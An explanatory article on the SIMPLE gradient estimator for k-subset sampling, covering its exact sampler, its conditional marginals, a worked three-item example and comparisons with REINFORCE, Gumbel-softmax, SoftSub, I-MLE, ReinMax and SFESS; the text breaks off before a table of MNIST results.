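# The SIMPLE gradient estimator for k-subset sampling

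## The task: training a network that must choose exactly k items

Some neural networks have to pick a fixed number of items from a longer list before making a prediction. One such network reads a beer review, picks ten of its words, and predicts the reviewer's rating from those ten words alone. The ten words serve as an explanation of the prediction, since the part of the network that makes it receives no other words. The training data contain only reviews and ratings, with no labels for which words to pick, so the network has to learn which to pick from its errors in predicting the rating.

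Researchers call this operation k-subset sampling, and they also use it for tasks other than analysing beer reviews. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) uses it to choose the neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) uses it to select the objects in a picture that support the answer to a question about it.

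SIMPLE is a method for training networks that must choose exactly k items. It draws a subset of exactly k items whenever the network runs, and sends the training signal back through the exact probability that each item is in the subset. Kareem Ahmed and Zhe Zeng, who share first authorship, developed it with Mathias Niepert and Guy Van den Broeck. They posted the paper in October 2022 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2023. A June 2024 revision corrects a typo in Theorem 1.

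### From scores to a subset

The model has three parts. An encoder reads the input and gives each of the n items a logit θ, a real-valued score that is higher for items more likely to be chosen. A sampler turns the n logits into a vector z of zeros and ones, with exactly k ones. A downstream network makes a prediction using only the items whose entry in z is 1. A loss function then measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The forward pass runs these steps from input to loss. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, computing the derivatives used to adjust each parameter.

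The sampler needs a probability distribution over subsets. SIMPLE starts from n independent yes/no variables, where item i comes up "yes" with probability $\sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, the sigmoid of its logit. Left alone, these variables would select seven words from one review and fourteen from the next. The k-subset distribution keeps only the outcomes with exactly k ones and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

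$$p_\theta\Big(z \,\Big|\, \sum_i z_i = k\Big) = \frac{\prod_i \sigma(\theta_i)^{z_i}\,(1-\sigma(\theta_i))^{1-z_i}}{P\big(\sum_i z_i = k\big)} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i \theta_i z_i\big)}{\sum_{z'} \exp\big(\sum_i \theta_i z'_i\big)}$$

The sum in the last denominator runs over every vector z′ with exactly k ones, so a subset's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total score.

Take three items, of which the network must choose two. Their unconditioned probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which correspond to logits of about 1.386, 0 and −1.386. Three subsets are possible:

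| Subset | Probability before conditioning | Probability given exactly two items |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 16/21 ≈ 0.762 |
| {1,3} | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| {2,3} | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |

The middle column adds up to 0.42, so independent choices would produce a two-item subset only 42% of the time. Dividing each entry by 0.42 gives the last column.

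Conditioning also makes the previously independent items depend on one another, because exactly two must be chosen. If item 1 is in, item 3 is also in with probability 1/5 (4/21 divided by 20/21). If item 1 is out, item 3 must be in, because {2,3} is the only subset left. This dependence makes the problem harder than training n separate switches, because changing one item's logit changes every other item's probability of being chosen.

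### Why a sampled subset passes no gradient back

Training aims to lower the expected loss, $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(z)]$, where ℓ(z) is the loss when the downstream network receives the subset z. With three items, the expected loss is 16/21 times the loss for {1,2}, plus 4/21 times the loss for {1,3}, plus 1/21 times the loss for {2,3}. This expression is smooth in the logits, so it has a gradient. But computing it exactly takes one run of the downstream network per subset, and a hundred-word review has about 17 trillion subsets of ten words. In practice, a training step can evaluate only one sampled subset or a handful.

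Ordinary backpropagation cannot pass a useful gradient through a sample. One way to sample in the example is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and return {1,2} if u is below 0.762, {1,3} if it lies between 0.762 and 0.952, and {2,3} otherwise. Suppose u is 0.5. Raising item 1's logit by 0.01 moves the first boundary from 0.7619 to 0.7623, but the sampler still returns {1,2}. The output has not changed, so its derivative is zero, except when u sits exactly on a boundary, where the output jumps. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same obstacle for a single binary unit, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no gradient can flow. Moving the boundary does change the expected loss, which is averaged over all values of u, but the derivative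 of a single sample does not capture that change.

A gradient estimator approximates the gradient of the expected loss from one or a few samples. Its output $g$ varies from sample to sample. Its bias is $\mathbb{E}[g] - \nabla_\theta L$, the difference between the average estimate and the true gradient. Its variance is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2$, the scatter of the estimates around their average. Averaging over more samples reduces variance but takes more computation and does not remove bias. Most of the methods below allow some bias because a small bias often harms training less than high variance does.

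### Earlier estimators and what each gives up

The oldest answer, the score function estimator or REINFORCE, has no bias. It rests on a rule of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. That turns the gradient of an expectation into an expectation that one can sample:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

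The score-function estimator draws a subset, computes its loss, and multiplies the loss by the gradient of the subset's log-probability. It uses only the value of the loss, so the downstream network need not be differentiable, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose every subset in the running example has a loss of 10, so that the true gradient is zero. For item 1's logit, the estimator returns about +0.48 when item 1 is in the subset, which happens 20 times in 21, and about −9.5 otherwise. These average to zero, but any single estimate is wrong. Subtracting a constant baseline from the loss reduces the noise, and in this example a baseline of 10 would remove it entirely. Bengio and colleagues derive the best constant for binary units. Real losses differ between subsets, however, so some noise remains. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*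 that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sample. According to Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025), in *SFESS*, earlier work on k-subsets dismissed the approach because of its reputation for high variance.

Jang and colleagues took another route, which was to replace the discrete sample with a smooth one. They begin with a known trick for choosing one item out of n: add independent random noise $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each item's log-probability $\log \pi_i$, and take the item with the largest total. This gives exact samples, but taking the largest is again a hard choice. So they substitute a softmax, which spreads the choice over all items:

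$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The randomness now comes from the noise, so y is a differentiable function of the probabilities and backpropagation works as usual. Lowering the temperature τ brings y closer to a 0/1 choice but makes the gradients vary more. Because y is a relaxation, the downstream network trains on fractions of items. This is a poor fit for a model meant to explain its output through ten words, since traces of all hundred remain in its training input. Gumbel-softmax also picks only one item, and treating each ten-word subset as a single item would again mean handling 17 trillion subsets.

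Xie and Ermon extended the idea to subsets in a method later called SoftSub. They add Gumbel noise to the scores as before, but take the k largest totals instead of the single largest. To make this differentiable, they run k softmaxes in a row. After each one, they lower every item's score according to the share it has just received, so an item that took nearly all of one round gets little of the next. The shares from all the rounds add up to k. This fixed a defect in L2X, an earlier explainer that drew k words independently and merged the draws, so the same word could come up twice and leave fewer than k selected. Like Gumbel-softmax, the relaxation is biased, and Xie and Ermon warn that at high temperatures the bias may lead a model to optimise something far from the true objective.

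Even at zero temperature, SoftSub also samples from a different distribution than the k-subset distribution. Taking the k largest noisy scores is equivalent to drawing items one at a time without replacement, where each remaining item is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, $e^{\theta_i}$. In the running example, the weights are 4, 1 and 1/4, and this procedure picks the subset {2,3} about 2.1% of the time, against 4.8% under the k-subset distribution. The probability of {1,2} is higher by the same amount. Neither distribution is inherently correct, but a gradient for one is not a gradient for the other.

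The straight-through estimator keeps the discrete sample in the forward pass and uses an approximate derivative in the backward pass. Bengio and colleagues credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The original form, for a binary unit, treats the hard threshold as the identity function during backpropagation, so the loss derivative passes unchanged from the unit's 0/1 output to its input. More generally, one differentiates a smooth stand-in for the sample, such as the probability that the unit is on. Jang and colleagues use their softmax sample as the stand-in. The downstream network receives discrete choices during training, but the gradient estimate is biased because the derivative belongs to a quantity that the network never received. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate has the right sign with a single layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed with more layers. *Exact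 Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the estimator to simulations in which discrete reactions fire one after another, and reports that it optimises well despite its bias.

For k-subsets, a good stand-in is hard to find. The obvious candidate, each item's own sigmoid, ignores the constraint. In the running example, the sigmoids add up to 1.5, although every subset contains two items. Raising item 1's logit also leaves the sigmoids of items 2 and 3 unchanged, even though it makes both items less likely to be chosen.

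Implicit maximum likelihood estimation, or I-MLE, avoids the need for a stand-in by solving the selection problem twice. Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi (2021), in *Implicit MLE*, add noise ε to the logits and take the most probable subset under the noisy scores, which for k-subsets means the k highest. The downstream network runs on that subset, and backpropagation gives $\nabla_z \ell$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of z. I-MLE then shifts the logits against this derivative, to $\theta' = \theta - \lambda \nabla_z \ell$, and picks the top k again with the same noise. In the form that Tilli and Vu give, the estimate is the difference between the two subsets, scaled by the step size λ:

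$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\big[\text{top-}k(\theta + \varepsilon) - \text{top-}k(\theta' + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Suppose the noise in the running example is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The noisy scores are then about 1.59, 0.10 and −0.99, and the top two items are 1 and 2. Suppose the derivatives of the loss are 0, 1 and −1, so swapping item 2 for item 3 looks like an improvement. With λ = 1, the shifted scores are 1.59, −0.90 and 0.01. The second selection is {1,3} and the estimate is (0, 1, −1), so a step of gradient descent lowers item 2's logit and raises item 3's. With λ = 0.5, the shifted scores are 1.59, −0.40 and −0.49, the selection stays at {1,2}, and the estimate is zero for every item.

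I-MLE therefore passes true subsets to the downstream network, but its performance depends heavily on a step size, λ, that the user has to set. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, trace this weakness to the method's use of a finite difference, and adjust λ during training to counter it. The estimate is also biased, and picking the top k noisy scores does not in general sample from the k-subset distribution. With Gumbel noise, it reproduces the draws without replacement described above, including the 2.1% figure.

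Ahmed and colleagues changed both the forward and backward passes of the straight-through estimator. The forward pass samples exactly from the k-subset distribution instead of approximating it by adding noise and sorting. The backward pass replaces the sample with each item's conditional marginal μ, the probability that the item is in the subset given that the subset has exactly k items. Unlike the sigmoids, these probabilities sum to k, and each depends on every logit. They can be computed exactly and efficiently, without summing over all 17 trillion subsets. The gradient is still biased because μ is only a smooth substitute for the sample.

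## Running the estimator: forward pass, backward pass and a worked example

SIMPLE depends on one number, the probability that n independent yes/no variables come up "yes" exactly k times. In the running example it is 0.42, the sum of the probabilities of three subsets. A hundred-word review has far too many subsets to add up, so SIMPLE computes the number with a small table. It uses the same table to sample the subset for the forward pass and to compute the marginals for the backward pass.

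### The probability of exactly k

Write $p_i$ for the sigmoid $\sigma(\theta_i)$, and $a[i,j]$ for the probability that exactly j of the first i items come up "yes". There are two ways to reach that count. Either item i comes up "no" and the first i−1 items supply all j, or item i comes up "yes" and they supply j−1. The items are independent before conditioning, so the probabilities multiply:

$$a[i,j] = a[i-1,j]\,(1-p_i) + a[i-1,j-1]\,p_i$$

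The table starts from $a[0,0]=1$, with zeros in the rest of that row. For the probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it fills in as follows:

| Items considered | None chosen | One chosen | Two chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The last cell is $a[3,2] = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.42$, which matches the sum over subsets. Each cell takes two multiplications and an addition, so the table takes O(nk) time. The table for choosing ten words out of a hundred has about 1,100 cells.

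Wijk and colleagues compute the same number by evaluating the product of the factors $(1-p_i) + p_i x$ at n+1 evenly spaced points on the complex unit circle, then recovering the probability of every count with a fast Fourier transform. This method suits their score function estimator, which needs only the probability. SIMPLE's sampler also reads the intermediate cells.

### Drawing the subset

The sampler goes through the items from last to first and keeps track of how many places are left to fill. When it reaches item i with j places left, it includes the item with probability

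$$\frac{a[i-1,j-1]\;p_i}{a[i,j]}$$

This is the share of $a[i,j]$ that comes from the "yes" term of the recursion. In the running example, the sampler begins at item 3 with two places left and includes it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.42 = 0.1/0.42 = 5/21. If item 3 is excluded, two places remain for two items, so the formula gives each probability 1. If item 3 is included, one place remains, and the sampler includes item 2 with probability 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1/5 and otherwise includes item 1. The subset {2,3} therefore has probability 5/21 × 1/5 = 1/21, and {1,3} has probability 5/21 × 4/5 = 4/21, as the k-subset distribution requires.

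The same cancellation happens for any n. In the product of the step probabilities, each intermediate table entry appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so every entry cancels except $a[n,k]$. Once the table is built, drawing a sample takes O(n) time, and further samples for the same input reuse the table.

Adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the k largest totals is easier to program, but it produces {2,3} about 2.1% of the time instead of 4.8%. This method is equivalent to drawing items one at a time, dividing each item's odds by the total odds of the items that remain, which starts at 4 + 1 + 1/4 = 5.25. Item 2 followed by item 3 has probability (1/5.25) × (0.25/4.25) ≈ 0.011, and item 3 followed by item 2 has probability (0.25/5.25) × (1/5) ≈ 0.010. Removing an item with high odds leaves a small total, which raises the probability of each remaining item on the next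 draw. This shifts probability toward subsets that contain such an item and away from those that don't.

With the Gumbel shortcut, SIMPLE's two passes would no longer match. Item 3 would appear in about 21.1% of the subsets sampled in the forward pass, while the backward pass would differentiate a marginal of 23.8%. Wijk and colleagues, who call the k-subset distribution by its name in sampling design, conditional Poisson sampling, use the shortcut anyway. They report satisfactory results but acknowledge that it adds some bias. They use it because the usual exact samplers need probabilities that already sum to k, and most of them work by rejection, drawing repeatedly until a sample qualifies. Sampling from the table is exact and needs neither rejection nor probabilities that sum to k. A simple test of an implementation is to average several thousand sampled subsets and compare the result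 with μ.

### The conditional marginals

One could find μ for item i by filling in a separate table for the other n−1 items, but that takes n tables. Theorem 1 of Ahmed and colleagues obtains all n marginals from a single derivative. In its corrected form, with $\alpha_i = \log p(z_i=1)$, the theorem reads

$$\mu_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_i} \log P\Big(\sum_m z_m = k\Big), \qquad \text{with } \log p(z_i=0) \text{ held constant.}$$

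The proof is short. Split the probability of exactly k by what happens to item i:

$$P\Big(\sum_m z_m = k\Big) = p_i A_i + (1-p_i)\,B_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the probability that exactly k−1 of the other items are included, and $B_i$ is the probability that exactly k of them are. If we treat $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ as separate variables, the derivative of the logarithm with respect to $\log p_i$ is $p_i A_i$ divided by the whole expression. Since $p_i A_i$ is the probability that item i is included and the total is k, this ratio is the conditional probability that item i is included, given a total of k. For item 1, $A_1$ is the probability that exactly one of items 2 and 3 is included, which is 0.5, so the marginal is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.42 = 20/21. The marginals of items 2 and 3 are 17/21 and 5/21, and the three add up to 2.

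Holding $\log p(z_i=0)$ constant looks odd, since the two probabilities must sum to 1 and one cannot really change without the other. The condition is a device for isolating the term $p_i A_i$. It is also the easiest thing to get wrong in code, because automatic differentiation follows every dependence that it finds. These are the results with and without it:

| Derivative of log P(exactly two) with respect to | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Sum |
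|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p, with log(1−p) constant | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.238 | 2 |
| log p, with log(1−p) changing too | 0.762 | 0.619 | 0.048 | 1.43 |
| the logit θ | 0.152 | 0.310 | 0.038 | 0.5 |

Only the first row contains the marginals. The numbers in the other rows also lie between 0 and 1 here, so they could be mistaken for probabilities, but they don't add up to k. Checking the sum catches both mistakes.

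The third row is $\mu_i - p_i$, for a reason that also suggests a cleaner way to compute μ. The probability of exactly k is a product of two factors:

$$P\Big(\sum_m z_m = k\Big) = Z_k(\theta)\prod_m (1-p_m), \qquad Z_k(\theta) = \sum_{z'} \exp\Big(\sum_m \theta_m z'_m\Big)$$

$Z_k$ is the denominator in the definition of the k-subset distribution. Differentiating $\log Z_k$ with respect to a logit gives $\mu_i$, and differentiating the log of the other factor gives $-p_i$. We can therefore drop the other factor, build the table from the odds $e^{\theta_i}$ instead of the probabilities, and differentiate with respect to the logits without holding anything constant. In the running example, $Z_2$ is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, and the terms containing item 1 make up 5/5.25 = 20/21 of it.

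Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming*, derive this form from the problem of finding the single best subset. The highest total score for j of the first i items also follows a recursion, in which each cell is the larger of the best score with item i and the best score without it. They replace this maximum with a smooth version. With Shannon entropy as the smoothing term, the maximum becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, the final cell becomes $\log Z_k$, and its gradient is SIMPLE's μ. They also prove that Shannon entropy is the only smoothing term in a broad class that makes the result independent of item order, so shuffling the words before filling in the table doesn't change SIMPLE's marginals.

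Their algorithm computes the derivative in an explicit second pass, which shows what automatic differentiation does. For each cell, this pass multiplies the probability that the sampler reaches it by the probability that the sampler includes the item there. The probability of reaching item 2 with two places left is 16/21, and the sampler then always includes it. The probability of reaching it with one place left is 5/21, and the sampler then includes it with probability 1/5. The marginal of item 2 is therefore 16/21 × 1 + 5/21 × 1/5 = 17/21.

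### Sending the gradient back

Backpropagation through the downstream network gives the loss derivatives $g = \nabla_z \ell$, as in I-MLE. SIMPLE then follows the straight-through idea and differentiates μ in place of the sample:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx J\,g, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mu_i}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The matrix J, the Jacobian of μ, has a familiar form. Since μ is the gradient of $\log Z_k$, J is the matrix of second derivatives, and for a distribution of this exponential kind it equals the covariance matrix of z:

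$$J_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] - \mu_i\mu_j$$

In the running example, items 1 and 2 are both in with probability 16/21, so their covariance is 16/21 − (20/21)(17/21) = −4/441. The full matrix is

$$J = \frac{1}{441}\begin{pmatrix} 20 & -4 & -16\\ -4 & 68 & -64\\ -16 & -64 & 80\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising item 2's logit by 0.1 raises its marginal by about 0.015. Nearly all of that increase comes from item 3's marginal, because item 1 is almost certain to be selected either way. Each row sums to zero because the marginals must still total 2 after any change to the logits.

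Take the downstream derivatives from the I-MLE example, g = (0, 1, −1). Multiplying gives

$$Jg = \tfrac{1}{441}\,(12,\;132,\;-144) \approx (0.027,\;0.299,\;-0.327)$$

A step of gradient descent lowers item 2's logit and raises item 3's. It also lowers item 1's slightly, because item 1 competes more with item 3 than with item 2. For these derivatives, I-MLE returned either (0, 1, −1) or all zeros, depending on its step size. SIMPLE has no such setting. J depends only on the logits, so all the randomness in the estimate comes from g, which can change with the sampled subset.

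For a hundred words, J has 10,000 entries, but there is no need to build the full matrix. Backpropagation uses the product of J's transpose with g. Because J is symmetric, this equals Jg, the rate at which μ changes when the logits move in the direction g, so one directional derivative gives the whole estimate. Ahmed and colleagues thank their reviewers for pointing this out, as it let them remove finite differences and the step size λ from the method.

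In the running example, taking a finite difference by moving the logits by the full vector g and subtracting the old marginals from the new ones gives about (0.026, 0.158, −0.184). The entries for items 2 and 3 are little more than half their correct size because μ is not linear in the logits. A much smaller step would reduce this error, but rounding error grows as the step shrinks.

In code, the sampling layer usually returns z + μ − stop_gradient(μ). The stop_gradient function leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero, so the layer outputs z but has the derivative of μ.

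When μ is computed with Theorem 1, $\log p(z_i=0)$ must be held constant in the first derivative but not in the second, which differentiates μ by the logits. Ahmed and colleagues mention stop_gradient as a way to hold it constant, and this works for computing μ. But if the term stays cut off in the second derivative, each entry of the estimate is multiplied by $1-p_i$, and the result becomes (0.005, 0.150, −0.261). The marginals still sum to 2, so the earlier check passes, but the entries of the estimate sum to −0.106 instead of zero. One remedy is to compute $\log p_i$ and $\log(1-p_i)$ separately from the logit, pass them to the table as two inputs, and take the first derivative with respect to $\log p_i$ alone. Building the table from odds also avoids the problem.

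### Cost, parallel hardware and large n

Filling the table takes O(nk) steps when one processor computes the cells one at a time. A graphics processor can compute all the cells of a row at once, because each row depends only on the row before it. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues do this, which reduces the time to O(n) parallel steps with O(nk) memory. When memory is limited, they suggest storing part of the table and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

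Ahmed and colleagues go further with a divide-and-conquer version. It splits the items into two halves, finds the distribution of the count in each half, and combines them:

$$P(\text{total}=j) = \sum_{m=0}^{j} P(\text{left}=m)\;P(\text{right}=j-m)$$

The algorithm splits each half again until single items remain. In the running example, the probabilities of selecting zero, one or two of items 1 and 2 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and item 3 has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 for zero and one. The probability of two in total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42, as before. Sampling moves down the same tree, drawing how many of the k items come from the left half and then sampling the two halves in parallel. The tree has about log n levels, and adding up at most k+1 products at each level takes O(log k) parallel steps, so the total is O(log k log n).

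SoftSub needs O(k log n) because its k softmaxes have to run one after another. For choosing ten words out of a hundred, ignoring constants, that is roughly 66 steps, compared with 22 for SIMPLE. The gap widens as k grows. In *Probabilistically Rewired Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Qian, Manolache and colleagues (2023) use SIMPLE to choose edges in a graph, where the number of candidates can be as high as the square of the number of nodes. They give the same logarithmic cost for sampling and marginals, but the network that scores the candidates still has to process every one, so they first shorten the list with simple heuristics.

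In the paper's divide-and-conquer version, Algorithms 5 and 6 split a range of items from l to u at ⌊u/2⌋, but they should split it at the midpoint, ⌊(l+u)/2⌋. The printed formula works for the first split but fails afterwards. With three items, the first split separates item 1 from items 2 and 3. The next split, of the range from 2 to 3, is at ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, which lies outside the range. One side is therefore empty, the other is the same range again, and the recursion never ends.

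When n is large, the recursion should also be computed in log space. With 300 items at probability 0.5, the probability that exactly ten are selected is about 7 × 10⁻⁷³. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the sampler then divides by zero. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed et al., 2023) gives the log-space recursion, in which products become sums and a numerically stable log-sum-exp function replaces addition.

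However, they train classifiers on data that give only the number of positive examples in each group, using the log-probability of the correct count as the training signal. Their code derives $\log(1-p_i)$ from $\log p_i$, which is correct for that purpose. Anyone who reuses it for SIMPLE and differentiates with respect to $\log p_i$ without further precautions will get the marginals that sum to 1.43.

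In log space, impossible cells, such as the one for choosing two items out of one, hold log 0 = −∞. Differentiating a log-sum-exp of two such entries gives 0/0, so NaN values in the gradient often mean that the code is differentiating through cells it should have skipped.

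## Checking the gradient and choosing between estimators

SIMPLE draws exact samples and computes the marginals μ and their Jacobian J exactly. Its only approximation is to assume that a small change in μ would change the sampled subset z by the same amount.

This approximation is exact when the loss is linear in z. If ℓ(z) = c + g·z for a fixed vector g, the expected loss is c + g·μ and its gradient is Jg. SIMPLE returns this gradient from every sample, with no bias or variance. For other losses, g changes with the subset, and the average estimate generally differs from the true gradient.

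### How large the bias can be

The running example is small enough to measure the difference by hand. The calculation below uses the loss from Ahmed and colleagues' synthetic test, ‖z − b‖², which is the squared distance between the subset z and a target vector b. The calculation itself is not in their paper. With b = (0, 1, 0), the loss is 1 if item 2 is in the subset and 3 if it is not, so the true gradient is −2 times the second column of J. This equals (8, −136, 128)/441, or about (0.018, −0.308, 0.290), so gradient descent should raise item 2's logit and lower item 3's.

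SIMPLE works from the loss derivatives g = 2(z − b), which depend on the sample:

| Sampled subset | Probability | g | Estimate Jg | Cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 16/21 | (2, 0, 0) | (0.091, −0.018, −0.073) | −0.28 |
| {1,3} | 4/21 | (2, −2, 2) | (0.036, −0.617, 0.580) | 1.00 |
| {2,3} | 1/21 | (0, 0, 2) | (−0.073, −0.290, 0.363) | 0.97 |
| Average | | | (0.073, −0.145, 0.073) | 0.89 |

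Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average estimate points in roughly the right direction but is 42% as long as the true gradient. The estimate from the most common subset, {1,2}, points slightly the wrong way. Item 2 already matches the target there, so its loss derivative is zero. As a result, g does not reflect that swapping item 2 for item 3 would raise the loss by 2.

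Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues give a general account of this error. They write the true gradient as a sum over pairs of subsets:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{z'} p(z') \sum_{z} \big(\ell(z)-\ell(z')\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, p(z)$$

The average of SIMPLE's estimate is the same sum, but with each loss difference ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′) replaced by its linear approximation g(z′)·(z − z′), where g(z′) is the slope of the loss at the sampled subset z′. The SIMPLE paper calls this an "unbiased first-order estimator", meaning that it is unbiased for the linear approximation. It is unbiased for the true gradient only if the approximation is exact, as it is for a linear loss.

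The bias also depends on how one writes the loss. Each entry of z is 0 or 1, so zᵢ² equals zᵢ, and the loss in the example equals 3 − 2z₂ on every subset. This form is linear, so SIMPLE's estimate becomes exact. The two formulas differ only at fractional values, which never occur, but they have different slopes. Replacing each zᵢ² in a loss with zᵢ removes that part of the bias. This is usually not possible when there is a neural network between z and the loss.

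A biased gradient can also change where training ends up. For the squared-distance loss, SIMPLE's average estimate is 2J(μ − b), which is the gradient of ‖μ − b‖², the loss evaluated at the marginals instead of at a subset. Suppose b = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Always choosing {1,2} is best and gives a loss of 1.14. SIMPLE's average estimate is zero at marginals of about (0.77, 0.67, 0.57), where the expected loss is 1.30, so training would stay near those marginals and the sampler would keep drawing worse subsets.

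### The synthetic test

Ahmed and colleagues ran their test with ten items and subsets of five. That gives only 252 subsets, so they could enumerate them all and compute the exact gradient. They drew b from a standard normal distribution and took 10,000 samples from each estimator. They measured error by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). This ignores the gradient's length, on the grounds that the learning rate can make up for it.

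"SIMPLE: A Gradient Estimator for k-Subset Sampling" reports the bias and variance of each estimator, and also the average distance between a single estimate and the exact gradient. An estimator can have a small bias even when its single estimates are far from the exact gradient. In the example above, the average estimate has a cosine distance of 0.11 from the exact gradient, while single estimates have an average distance of 0.97.

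The SIMPLE paper reports that its estimator had less bias and less variance than SoftSub, I-MLE and the score function estimator, and that its single estimates were the best aligned with the exact gradient. The claim about bias can't be right for the score function estimator, which is unbiased, as the same passage of the paper acknowledges. That estimator may have shown some measured bias because even an average of 10,000 noisy estimates differs slightly from the true gradient. The defensible claim is that SIMPLE had the least bias of the biased methods.

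Two ablations show that exact sampling in SIMPLE's forward pass mainly reduces bias, while exact marginals in its backward pass mainly reduce variance. The first version samples subsets exactly but estimates the marginals from samples, and it had less bias and more variance than I-MLE. The authors attribute this to I-MLE's noisy top-k selection, which favours the most probable subset and so keeps its estimates close together but biased, whereas exact samples cover every subset. The second version combines exact marginals with I-MLE's approximate samples, and it had less variance than I-MLE.

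This is good evidence that both parts of SIMPLE help, but the test covers only one, rather easy loss. On subsets of a fixed size, ‖z − b‖² is a linear function of z, so all of SIMPLE's bias comes from the way the loss is written. That bias is 2Jμ, which doesn't depend on b and vanishes when all the logits are equal, so the test result depends on the logits used.

### Choosing one item out of n

When k is 1, the k-subset distribution is a softmax over the items, and SIMPLE is an alternative to straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The two differ only in the backward pass, where Gumbel-softmax differentiates a softmax of the noisy scores and SIMPLE differentiates the softmax without the noise. Ahmed and colleagues measured lower bias and variance for SIMPLE over 10,000 samples, and a lower loss when training an autoencoder.

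More recent results point the other way. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) compared seven estimators for one-item choices by training variational autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a code and then reconstructs the image from it. Training minimizes the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that stray from a prior distribution. The plain straight-through estimator, which at a temperature of 1 is identical to SIMPLE with k = 1, came last in all six settings. With codes made of thirty ten-way choices, its negative ELBO on test images was 136.5, compared with 101.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

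The temperatures there were 1.3 to 1.5 instead of 1, so this is not quite a test of SIMPLE. But those values were tuned, and a temperature of 1 is unlikely to close a gap of 35. The two papers' results on autoencoders are hard to reconcile.

Wang and Bui start from ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 to reduce straight-through bias. ReinMax predicts a loss difference by averaging the slopes at both ends instead of using the slope at one end. In the running example, the slope at {1,2} gives a predicted change of 0 for moving to {1,3}, and the slope at {1,3} gives 4. Their average, 2, is the correct change, and averaging is exact for any quadratic loss. ReinMax scored 100.8 in the thirty-choice setting.

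ReinMax reduces bias but increases variance. In one trained autoencoder, its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for plain straight-through. Wang and Bui propose two variants that give up a little of the bias reduction for less variance, and one or the other had the best test score in five of the six settings. Both variants average over extra noise samples, and estimators that do this generally take about three times as long as the others.

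ReinMax covers only one-item choices, but the same averaging works for k-subsets. The gradient of log p(z) with respect to the logits is z − μ, and substituting this into the sum over pairs gives the estimate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J + (z-\mu)(z-\mu)^\top\big]\,g$$

Averaged over the three subsets in the running example, this equals the true gradient, (8, −136, 128)/441. It needs no extra run of the downstream network. Neither paper tests it. The second term varies with the sample, so it will probably be noisier than SIMPLE, as ReinMax is noisier than straight-through.

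### An unbiased rival with 32 samples

The strongest challenge to SIMPLE comes from the method it was meant to replace. Wijk and colleagues revived the score function estimator for k-subsets under the name SFESS. For each input they draw N subsets, usually 32, and compare each subset's loss with the average loss of the others:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\ell(z^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell(z^{(i)})\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z^{(j)})$$

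A subset that does better than the rest becomes more probable. The baseline for each subset adds no bias because it comes only from the other samples.

They compared the estimators on three tasks, with five training runs for each result. In feature selection, the model picks 30 or 50 of an image's 784 pixels and reconstructs the whole image from them. In the autoencoder task, each image's code consists of ten subsets of five items out of ten, or twenty subsets of ten out of twenty. In the nearest-neighbour task, the model learns to place images so that those with the same label lie close together, and training samples 10 neighbours from 128 candidates. These are the MNIST results:

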